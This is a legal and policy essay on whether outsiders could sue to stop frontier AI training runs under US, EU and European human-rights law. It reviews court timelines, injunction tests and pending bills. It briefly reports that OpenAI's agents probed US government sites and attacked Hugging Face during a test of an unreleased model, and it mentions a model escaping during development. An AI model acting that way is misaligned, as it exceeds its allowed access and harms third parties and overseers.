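Developers rarely publish the length of their training runs, so the available figures are estimates, and some are several years old. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, probably around 2027, because beyond that, developers do better to wait for newer chips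 and methods.

Courts are much slower. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025) shows that the D.C. Circuit took a median of 17.1 months, or about 520 days, to decide appeals from federal agencies in the year to September 2025. Reaching the last main brief alone took a median of seven months.

The example licence law has no clause sending cases directly to an appeals court, so a challenge would start with a trial judge. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* (2025) gives a median of 36.1 months from filing in the lower court to the D.C. Circuit's decision. That figure is only a rough guide because it covers many kinds of case, including criminal ones. It also includes the appeal, so the trial judge would rule earlier.

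The D.C. Circuit can move faster when there is a deadline. In May 2024, TikTok challenged a law that would ban the app in January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Both sides wanted a quick ruling, the case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, and the judges decided it in 213 days.

Suppose the outsider sues on the day the agency grants the licence in the example:

| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| Developer applies | 0 |
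| Agency grants the licence, training starts, outsider sues | 90 |
| 100-day run ends | 190 |
| D.C. Circuit rules, at the speed of the TikTok case | 303 |
| A nine-month run would have ended | 364 |
| D.C. Circuit rules, at the median speed for agency cases | 610 |
| D.C. Circuit rules after a trial court, at the median speed | 1,189 |

At the median speed for agency cases, the ruling would come 420 days after the developer had finished the model. If the training run lasted nine months, the ruling would still come 246 days after it ended. Only a case as urgent as TikTok's would be decided before the nine-month run ended, and even then the developer would already have usable checkpoints.

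If the agency could also issue tolling orders and took as long as FERC did over Atlantic Sunrise, the outsider could not sue until day 396. The median ruling would then come on day 916, about two years after the run ended.

### Stopping the run while the case continues

A challenger can ask a judge to stop the training before deciding the whole case. A stay would suspend the licence, making it illegal to continue training. A preliminary injunction would order the agency or the developer to do or not do something. Judges can grant either within days or weeks, but the requirements are demanding.

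The Supreme Court set out the test for injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because it could injure whales. The Court held that someone who wants an injunction must show that:

- she is likely to win the case
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
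- the balance of hardships favours her
- the order is in the public interest

A lower court had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, and the Court said this was too lenient. The Court also thought the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to the whales. The test for a stay is very similar.

The D.C. Circuit said in *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985) that the harm must be "both certain and great". The resident near the data centre can show that generator fumes are close to certain, but a judge may not think 100 days of them is a great harm. The safety group's member fears a far greater harm, but she cannot show that it is certain or even likely. If she thinks the run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing her, she fails this part of the test on her own estimate, even if she has standing.

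The developer would also claim irreparable harm of its own. Legion, the legal software company that challenged the government's order against Anthropic, argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. A developer with rivals close behind would make the same argument.

A judge can also require the challenger to promise money to cover the other side's losses if the challenger turns out to be wrong. At the rent assumed earlier, a developer with 11,600 idle chips would lose about $557,000 a day. Judges often ask public interest groups for only a token amount, but are not required to.

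### Can a case outlive the run?

If the outsider does not get a stay, her case may become moot, meaning no live dispute remains. By day 190 the resident would no longer be breathing fumes from this run, and cancelling the licence would not help her. The safety group's member would be less likely to face this problem, because the model she fears would exist and a judge could still, in principle, restrict its use.

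Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to happen again but always end too quickly for a full hearing. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a business owned by a disabled veteran claimed the government had not followed the law on reserving contracts for such businesses. The contracts had ended, but the Supreme Court heard the case because less than two years was too short for complete review. A 100-day training run easily meets that requirement for short duration.

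The claimant must also reasonably expect the same thing to happen to her again. The resident can point out that developers train new models regularly and that the data centre is still two miles from her house. The developer will reply that its next model will have different abilities and safeguards. She therefore has a better chance if she raises a legal question that will come up with every run, such as whether the agency may license a run without a plan for testing checkpoints.

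She would also need to have asked for a stay. In *Armstrong v. FAA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that a person who fails to seek an available stay generally cannot argue later that the dispute evaded review. An outsider therefore has reason to request a stay even if she expects to lose. The exception would not stop the run she sued over, but a ruling on day 610 could decide how the agency handles the next application.

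Defendants can also end a dispute by stopping the conduct being challenged, but courts are suspicious of this because the defendant may resume once the case is dismissed. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off its No Fly List while he was suing over it, and declared that it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end the case, because the government had failed to show that it would not put him on the list again.

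Under that test, a pause like OpenAI's in September would not make a federal lawsuit moot, because the company planned to resume training and expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### The case against earlier review

People who want to build things have good reasons to dislike early lawsuits. Most of the evidence comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental studies. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found lawsuits against 28% of 355 major projects whose studies were completed between 2010 and 2018. Solar projects, which many environmentalists support, were among the most likely to face one.

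*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, covers 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the environmental study or permit and the end of the case.

These figures do not mean that lawsuits delay projects by 4.2 years. The review left out shorter cases that ended before reaching an appeals court, and a company can usually keep building unless a judge stops it. But lenders may refuse to finance a project while its permit is in doubt, so even a weak lawsuit can sometimes delay construction without a court order. An AI developer that pays for a run with its own cash would be less exposed to this kind of delay than a small solar company.

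In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court was worried about delay. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the board had not properly considered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, about three and a half years after the board's decision. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail a study needs and which effects it covers, and that courts need not cancel an approval over a flawed study unless a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

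If the AI agency had to publish an environmental study, a developer would rely on this case. It could argue that a hacker who steals the weights and attacks a hospital is as separate from the training run as a new oil well is from a railway. That argument would be much weaker if Congress had told the agency to consider theft and misuse before granting a licence. The outsider would also do well to challenge the agency's reading of the law where she can, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. Courts defer most to the agency on the scientific question that worries her most, which is how dangerous the model is.

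Rival developers might use early review to delay each other, as trucking companies were accused of doing when they needed government permission to operate on particular routes. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), smaller companies accused larger ones of opposing nearly all their applications, with or without grounds. The Supreme Court held that this could break competition law if the objections were a sham. But a company may lawfully bring a genuine case against a rival, even if it mostly hopes to slow the rival down, and AI developers could easily find one reasonable objection to each other's safety plans.

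A judge who reviews the run early also has to rely on predictions. On day 90 nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and the developer may have overestimated or underestimated its abilities. By day 190 the judge could look at test results. This is the best argument for waiting, and the Court accepted a version of it in the Ohio forest case.

Training a model is mostly irreversible, though a court could order the developer to delete the weights. Regulators have done something similar. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, required it to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. But deletion would not remove copies that thieves had already taken or that the developer had released to the public. It also would not undo anything the model had already done, or make the developer's staff forget what they had learned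 from building it.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how long the run has to wait. Stopping every challenged run until day 610 would let any objector with standing stop frontier training for more than a year, and since agencies win most of these cases, many of those delays would achieve nothing. A short, automatic pause would be much easier to defend. If a licence took effect 30 days after the agency granted it, the outsider would have time to ask for a stay before training began. On the same assumptions about chips, the wait would cost the developer at most about $17 million, and less if it applied earlier or used the chips for something else.

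Federal air pollution law already has a stronger version of this pause. When someone appeals a federal permit for a large new plant to the Environmental Protection Agency's appeals board, the permit generally does not take effect, and the company cannot start building, until the board decides. If the board rules for the company, building can usually go ahead even if opponents then go to court.

A second hearing partway through the run, say on day 50, would help in court too, because it would produce a new final decision that an outsider could challenge with test results in the record. The developer would object that its chips would sit idle while officials read the results, and that it had already paid for half the run. Unless the judge granted a stay within days, the run would probably end before the agency finished its brief.

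## Would the bills before Congress let outsiders into court?

As of early December 2026, the three leading bills would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models, mostly after training. None would require a developer to get a licence before a training run, so none would produce the decision that the outsider in the example is waiting to challenge.

The bills also have very little time left, because any that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority, so the wording could still change.

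### The FRONTIER Act: a register and an emergency brake

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years have extra duties. For example, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department.

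The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details, though the requirement to have one resembles a licence to train. The company renews it once a year, and officials do not assess any particular run. A company that trained without one would owe $10,000 a day, or $1 million over a 100-day run. That is less than 1% of what the most capable models already cost by 2024. An attorney general could also ask a judge to enforce the requirement, but the company could end the case by submitting the form and paying the fee.

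Private organisations would make the harder judgements. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about an earlier draft, defended this arrangement, arguing that reliable tests do not exist yet and that a market for verification would fund their development.

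That may be true, but it leaves the outsider with no official action to challenge, because a verifier is not an agency. She could not sue the verifier for carelessness either. The bill makes an exception only for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's "willful misconduct", which the victim or her family would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This appears to be the only private lawsuit the bill creates.

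Under the bill's strongest power, the emergency order, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". Because only the risk has to be imminent, the harm itself can still be quite unlikely. The Secretary could therefore stop a run on evidence that would not get the safety group's member past *Clapper*, because Article III's limits apply only to courts.

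According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington could then review the order, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The summary lists no hearing for anyone else.

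An outsider who wanted an order would have to persuade the Secretary, who "may" issue one but doesn't have to, and *Heckler v. Chaney* makes a refusal very hard to challenge. If the developer went to court, the outsider could file a brief supporting the government. The outsider could also ask to join the case on the government's side, but the D.C. Circuit has often required people who do this to show standing.

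The time limits could also make it harder for the developer to challenge an order in court. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days and cost the developer about $75 million in idle chips, at the rent assumed earlier. Yet both orders would normally expire long before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The developer would then need the exception for short disputes that are likely to recur to keep its case alive, just as the outsider would after a 100-day run.

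The July bill would let anyone confidentially report a safety incident, such as a theft of model weights, and comment on proposed regulations. However, the department would have to review only the incident reports that came from developers. Because the regulator could raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it, it could grant a developer's petition to cover fewer runs but not an outsider's petition to cover more.

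*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called FRONTIER "still a visibility bill at heart". That description seems fair except for the emergency orders. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues reported that the new version, like the old one, sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Approval after training

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the three bills that would create a full licensing system. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. By then, the developer would already have trained the model and could have been using it internally.

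The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December and which expired two weeks later, would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill treated a company as a developer once it took steps to start a training run above 10^26 operations. But the office would have reviewed models only before deployment, which the bill defined as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody.

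Requiring approval before release would still help some outsiders. Unless Congress provided otherwise, an approval would be a final agency action that a person with an injury could challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. This challenge would be stronger than one to a training licence in one respect, because the record would contain test results instead of predictions. A hospital could point to a test in which the model broke into software like its own. But the approval would come too late for a person who feared that someone would steal the weights or that the model would escape during development.

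The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft on 2 December, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing models.

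Computation is an obvious input to limit, and limiting it could control the size of a training run. Such a limit is the closest any of the three bills comes to regulating training in advance. An outsider who thought a limit was too generous would probably have to wait to sue until a particular run threatened her.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help Hugging Face more than anything in the FRONTIER Act would, because it could seek damages for the attack OpenAI's agents have already made on it. Another House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Rules like these may make developers more careful, but they do not let anyone sue before the harm occurs.

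*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties, targeted emergency powers and due process. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months, during which a developer could finish several 100-day training runs.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, that an operator offers to others, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A model still in training would not qualify because it has earned nothing. Representatives introduced the bill two days after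 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably would not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

The proposal closest to a training licence comes from a developer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that on 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. If Congress adopted the wait and published the assessments, an outsider would have time to ask a judge for a stay before the new model contributed much to the next training run.

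### What the states allow

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general and gives private people no right to sue under it. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, but an auditor's job doesn't include suing the company.

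California does let one group of private people sue. Employees who work on the risks of frontier models can go to court if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. This protects the insiders most likely to know about a reckless run, but it doesn't let them challenge the run itself.

The nonprofits in San Francisco might base their unfair competition suit on the California law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers base such a suit on a federal statute even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. If a developer had promised in its framework to pause training when a model reached a certain level of ability, and then kept training, the nonprofits could ask the judge to enforce the promise. The developer would reply that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce the framework. It could also weaken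 the promise before training past that level.

The July version of FRONTIER could have defeated this argument. It barred states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, although it preserved laws that apply to businesses generally. The Unfair Competition Law would therefore have survived, but the nonprofits might have had no frontier AI statute to borrow. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft that preceded FRONTIER the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written" because of its wider ban on state laws. None of the three current bills would override stricter state laws.

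### Clauses that would help outsiders

Advocates of strict regulation have not made private lawsuits a priority. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. The letter's minimum demands did not include a right to sue. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI signed it two months before they sued the AI companies.

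A right to documents is the surest way to get an outsider into federal court. Anyone who requests a government record under the Freedom of Information Act and does not get it can sue without explaining why they want it. The Supreme Court relied on this principle in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The July FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders could not sue for them this way. Developers would have to publish the reports but could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of the redactions.

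Allowing any reader to request that review and get a written answer within 30 days would be a small change, but it would let the expert challenge a refusal in court. The judge could then order the release of the missing pages. The expert would still not get an order against the training run, but those pages might show that someone else had a claim.

A right to comment is less useful to an outsider. It gives her a chance to influence the agency and may reveal a legal error, but under *Summers* she cannot sue over losing the chance to comment unless she has some other injury.

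A right to petition would be stronger if the agency had to answer by a deadline. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, anyone can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a dangerous chemical, and the agency has 90 days to respond. If it refuses, the petitioner can ask a federal judge to consider the evidence afresh. In 2016, campaigners used this procedure to seek a ban on fluoride in drinking water. A judge in San Francisco ruled in 2024 that the usual level of fluoride posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the agency to act.

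An AI law could let people petition for an emergency order in the same way. But the fluoride campaigners could name people who drank the water every day, and hardly anyone has comparable contact with a model in training. Their case also took nearly eight years.

A citizen suit clause would probably survive in federal court if the people using it had an injury, as the NAACP's case against xAI suggests. Congress would need to keep the notice period short, because many citizen suit laws make people wait 60 days after warning the defendant, which would use up most of a 100-day run. Even a carefully written clause would not let the safety group's member sue over a danger that everyone shares.

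State attorneys general could do more for her. The July FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general who opt in sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million a day and for an order to comply with the law. Federal courts have long let states sue private companies to protect their residents. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue apple growers in Virginia who had turned away Puerto Rican workers. A developer might still argue that a state has no more standing than its residents when the feared disaster is speculative. That argument would be weaker if the developer had broken a definite rule and the state had already suffered an incident.

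If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations as a state, the bill would require a judge to put the state's case on hold. A binding federal settlement could then end the matter on terms the state considered useless.

Congress could also give private people a share of the penalties. Under the False Claims Act, someone who wins without the government's help usually gets 25 to 30% of the money recovered. The same share of a $1 million daily penalty over 100 days would be $25 to $30 million. That would tempt many employees to report an illegal run, even though they could not ask a judge to stop it.

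This option is less secure than it used to be. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that people who sue for the government under the False Claims Act exercise official power without a proper appointment. Most courts have rejected that argument, but a new law that let private people sue for the government in the same way would face the same challenge.

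### Secrets and speed

Some of this caution is justified. A rival might learn from a published application how a developer trains its models, and a thief might learn where to look for the weights. The July bill would let auditors see the full records, under rules that could ban copying and require them to read documents on the company's premises. A hearing board could apply similar rules to an outsider's expert, who could then use what she had seen to argue the safety group's case but could not tell the group about it.

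National security is harder to accommodate. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), opponents of a Navy weapons depot argued that the Navy should have studied the risks of storing nuclear weapons there. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any, which put the question of whether it had complied with the law "beyond judicial scrutiny". If the government classified the details of a training run, an outsider's right to a risk study could be just as useless.

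Speed matters to outsiders as well as to developers. A hearing for everyone with an interest would be a poor way to decide whether to shut down a model that was escaping. The nuclear rules give people up to 60 days just to ask for a hearing, so they would suit a planned run much better than an emergency.

### The developer's First Amendment claim

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction, holding that a censor must act within a short, fixed time and prove its case, and that a court must be able to rule promptly. The Court has been more relaxed about ordinary business licences. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J.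 Gifts* (2004), it held that a town licensing adult bookshops under neutral rules could rely on the normal court process, as long as judges avoided undue delay.

The case closest to AI licensing concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish a program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get proper court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not a binding precedent. But the panel's objections are a useful warning to Congress. The government issued the June 2026 order against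 Anthropic under an export law that still excludes ordinary court review.

A licence to train is probably easier to defend than a licence to release, because a developer that is training a model is running calculations on its own chips, not communicating with the public. The developer could argue that writing a book is also private and a state cannot license that, but a training run produces billions of numbers that nobody reads. Publishing the weights looks more like Bernstein's case. Even then, the government could rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did and not what it expressed. MONITOR's approval before release may therefore be more exposed to a free speech challenge than the example licence law.

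A right to information could cause a similar problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because it forced them to give opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its view of how dangerous its model is. It would have a weaker argument against having to publish facts, such as how much computation a run will use.

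If courts did apply *Freedman* to AI licences, outsiders might be worse off. The agency would have to decide quickly, leaving them little time to find an expert and object, and courts might treat the 30-day pause suggested earlier as another delay to the developer's speech. But Congress could give both sides a prompt court ruling by ordering the D.C. Circuit to hear all licensing challenges on the same fast schedule, whoever brings them. The July FRONTIER summary offers an expedited hearing only to the developer.

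## Would courts in Europe or Britain answer differently?

Developers do not need a licence to train an AI model in Europe or Britain either. But the European Union requires them to notify a regulator about large models, sometimes before training starts, and some European courts are more open to lawsuits by campaign groups than US federal courts are.

### Notifying Brussels

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the example licence law, so the developer's 100-day run would cross it on the tenth day. According to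 the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know the size of a run before it ends. The duty to notify could therefore arise before the run begins.

The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. It can argue that its model is exceptionally harmless. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can classify a model as risky even if nobody has notified the Commission about it. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers risky. None of these decisions permits or forbids a training run.

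Even this duty may not apply to some runs. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, the Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, and excludes models used for research or development before then. A developer that planned to keep a model in-house could argue that it had nothing to report.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about model safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also test a model and make its developer restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run.

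### Who can complain

Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator under *Article 85* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But the instructions for the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the developers' duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety group could use the tool to complain about a chatbot, but not about its developer's failure to check whether the underlying model was dangerous.

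In July, the Commission opened a separate channel for complaints about those duties. Only companies that build products on a model can use it, and only for models already on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must also give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* noted that the developer may be able to read the file, so a small company might hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

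A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). This route best suits the expert in the example, but unless she sat on the panel she would have to persuade its members. At least a simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). The AI Office then has two weeks to deal with it and may close it without acting (Springlex, *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*, 2025).

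The developer's own staff can report a breach of the AI Act anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches from retaliation, a change that eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* described before it took effect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the notification and complaint rules. It did give the AI Office more power over products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can now inspect the company's premises in the EU after a complaint about such a product. An inspection might uncover evidence about a future model, but the complaint still has to be about something the company has released.

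### Clementines and the climate

An outsider challenging a Commission decision would sue in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. If the decision is addressed to someone else, such as a developer, the EU treaties let her sue only when it is of "direct and individual concern" to her.

The European Court of Justice defined the second half of that phrase in 1963, in *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community*. A Hamburg company that imported clementines had challenged the Commission's refusal to let West Germany reduce the duty on them. The court held that the company had to have some attribute or circumstance that set it apart from everybody else, "just as in the case of the person addressed". The company had none, because anybody could start importing clementines.

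This test is much stricter than the American rule against generalised grievances. In *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021), families who farmed or worked in tourism, and a Swedish association of young Sami, challenged the EU's climate targets before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The EU planned to cut emissions by 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, and the applicants wanted a cut of at least 50 to 60%. Some families faced droughts, and others faced floods or heatwaves. The court held that climate change affects everyone in one way or another, and that being affected differently from other people did not make the families individually concerned, because otherwise everyone would have standing.

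In the American climate case brought by young people, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit accepted that some claimants had personal injuries but dismissed the case for other reasons.

The more people a measure harms, the fewer can challenge it, which lawyers call the "Plaumann paradox". The judges in *Carvalho* said the treaties left them no choice. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* argues that this confuses the treaty with the Court's own reading of it, since the treaty refers to "individual concern" without defining it. That seems right. In 2002 Advocate General Francis Jacobs, one of the Court's advisers, proposed asking whether a measure had a substantial adverse effect on the claimant's interests, but the Court refused. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2025) urged it to reconsider in a case about flavoured tobacco, and it refused again.

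Even the resident near the data centre would probably lose in Luxembourg. In *Stichting Greenpeace Council v Commission* (1998), people who lived and worked near two planned power stations in the Canary Islands objected to EU funding for them. The Court held that the funding affected them no differently from anyone else who lived, worked or visited there. It told them to use the Spanish courts, which can refer questions about EU law to Luxembourg. That route would not help much with frontier models, because the Commission supervises their developers itself and there may be no national decision to challenge.

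A licence law could still help campaign groups get standing. Under *Carvalho*, an association can get standing in three ways, one of which is through legislation that gives it procedural powers. If an EU licence law gave AI safety groups a right to be heard on each application, a group could probably sue when the Commission ignored it, though the judges might look only at whether the Commission had respected that right. In the United States, losing the chance to comment is not enough for standing under *Summers*, the Supreme Court's case on timber sales.

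The expert has a simpler way into court. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document, such as a developer's notification, and can sue if the Commission refuses. Because the refusal is addressed to her, she does not have to show that it concerns her individually, as the Plaumann test would otherwise require. But the Commission can withhold commercial secrets, and winning would get her at most the document, not an order stopping the training run.

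### Swiss reactors and Swiss pensioners

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is a separate court. It hears complaints against the 46 Council of Europe countries, including Britain, from people who claim to be victims of a human rights violation and have tried their national courts first.

The European Court of Human Rights' early nuclear cases came from Switzerland, where the government decided on reactor licences and objectors could not appeal to a court. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living four or five kilometres from the Mühleberg plant complained that they had been denied a court hearing. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees one in disputes over a person's civil rights, and Swiss law gave the neighbours a right to physical safety. The judges held by twelve votes to eight that the guarantee did not apply, because the neighbours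 had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent". Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, dissenting, asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could go to court.

Neighbours of another Swiss plant brought a similar case in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000) and lost by twelve votes to five. The majority thought the neighbours were really complaining about the dangers of nuclear power in general, and that each country should decide democratically how to regulate it.

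These neighbours would have done better before an American licensing board, which presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a reactor have standing. The Strasbourg court's test is at least as demanding as the US Supreme Court's "certainly impending" standard. A resident trying to stop an AI training run would find it harder to meet than the Swiss neighbours did, because it is easier to trace how radiation would reach a village than how a stolen model would harm one.

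The Court took a different approach to climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older women, and four of its members individually, argued that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The Court accepted that climate change may affect everyone, but it did not want everyone to be able to sue. It therefore required individuals to show intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for protection, an especially high bar that the four women did not meet.

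The association succeeded. It had to be lawfully established, have a purpose that included defending the human rights of its members or others, and be genuinely able to represent people threatened by climate change. It did not have to show that any member could have sued alone. By sixteen votes to one, the judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had missed its own 2020 emissions target. They also held unanimously that the Swiss courts should have heard the association's case properly.

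This is almost the reverse of the American rule in *Summers*, which requires an organisation to name a member who would be harmed. An AI safety group's 100,000 members would count in its favour in Strasbourg even if none lived near a data centre.

### Is there a human right to AI regulation?

To use this route, the safety group would have to show that a state has a duty to protect people from frontier AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states do have this duty. They treat the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm, as a general principle of international law. They conclude from it that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI, even though nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Under a strong version of the principle, developers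 would have to prove their products safe.

The best Strasbourg precedent for people trying to stop a training run is *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the Court cited the precautionary principle and held that Romania should have assessed the risks of a gold mine and informed the public. But the claimants lived about 100 metres from the works, and a dam there had already burst and released cyanide. The case shows that a state can violate human rights without proof that it made a particular person ill, but it is weaker support for a duty to prevent something that has never happened.

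Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or only allows them to. If it only allows them to, it would help a government defend a licence law against a developer but would not help an outsider demand one. The International Court of Justice has declined to read the principle as reversing the burden of proof, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge.

Others object that the benefits of AI are fairly certain and the existential risk is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. But holding a model back can also do irreversible harm to patients it might have helped cure.

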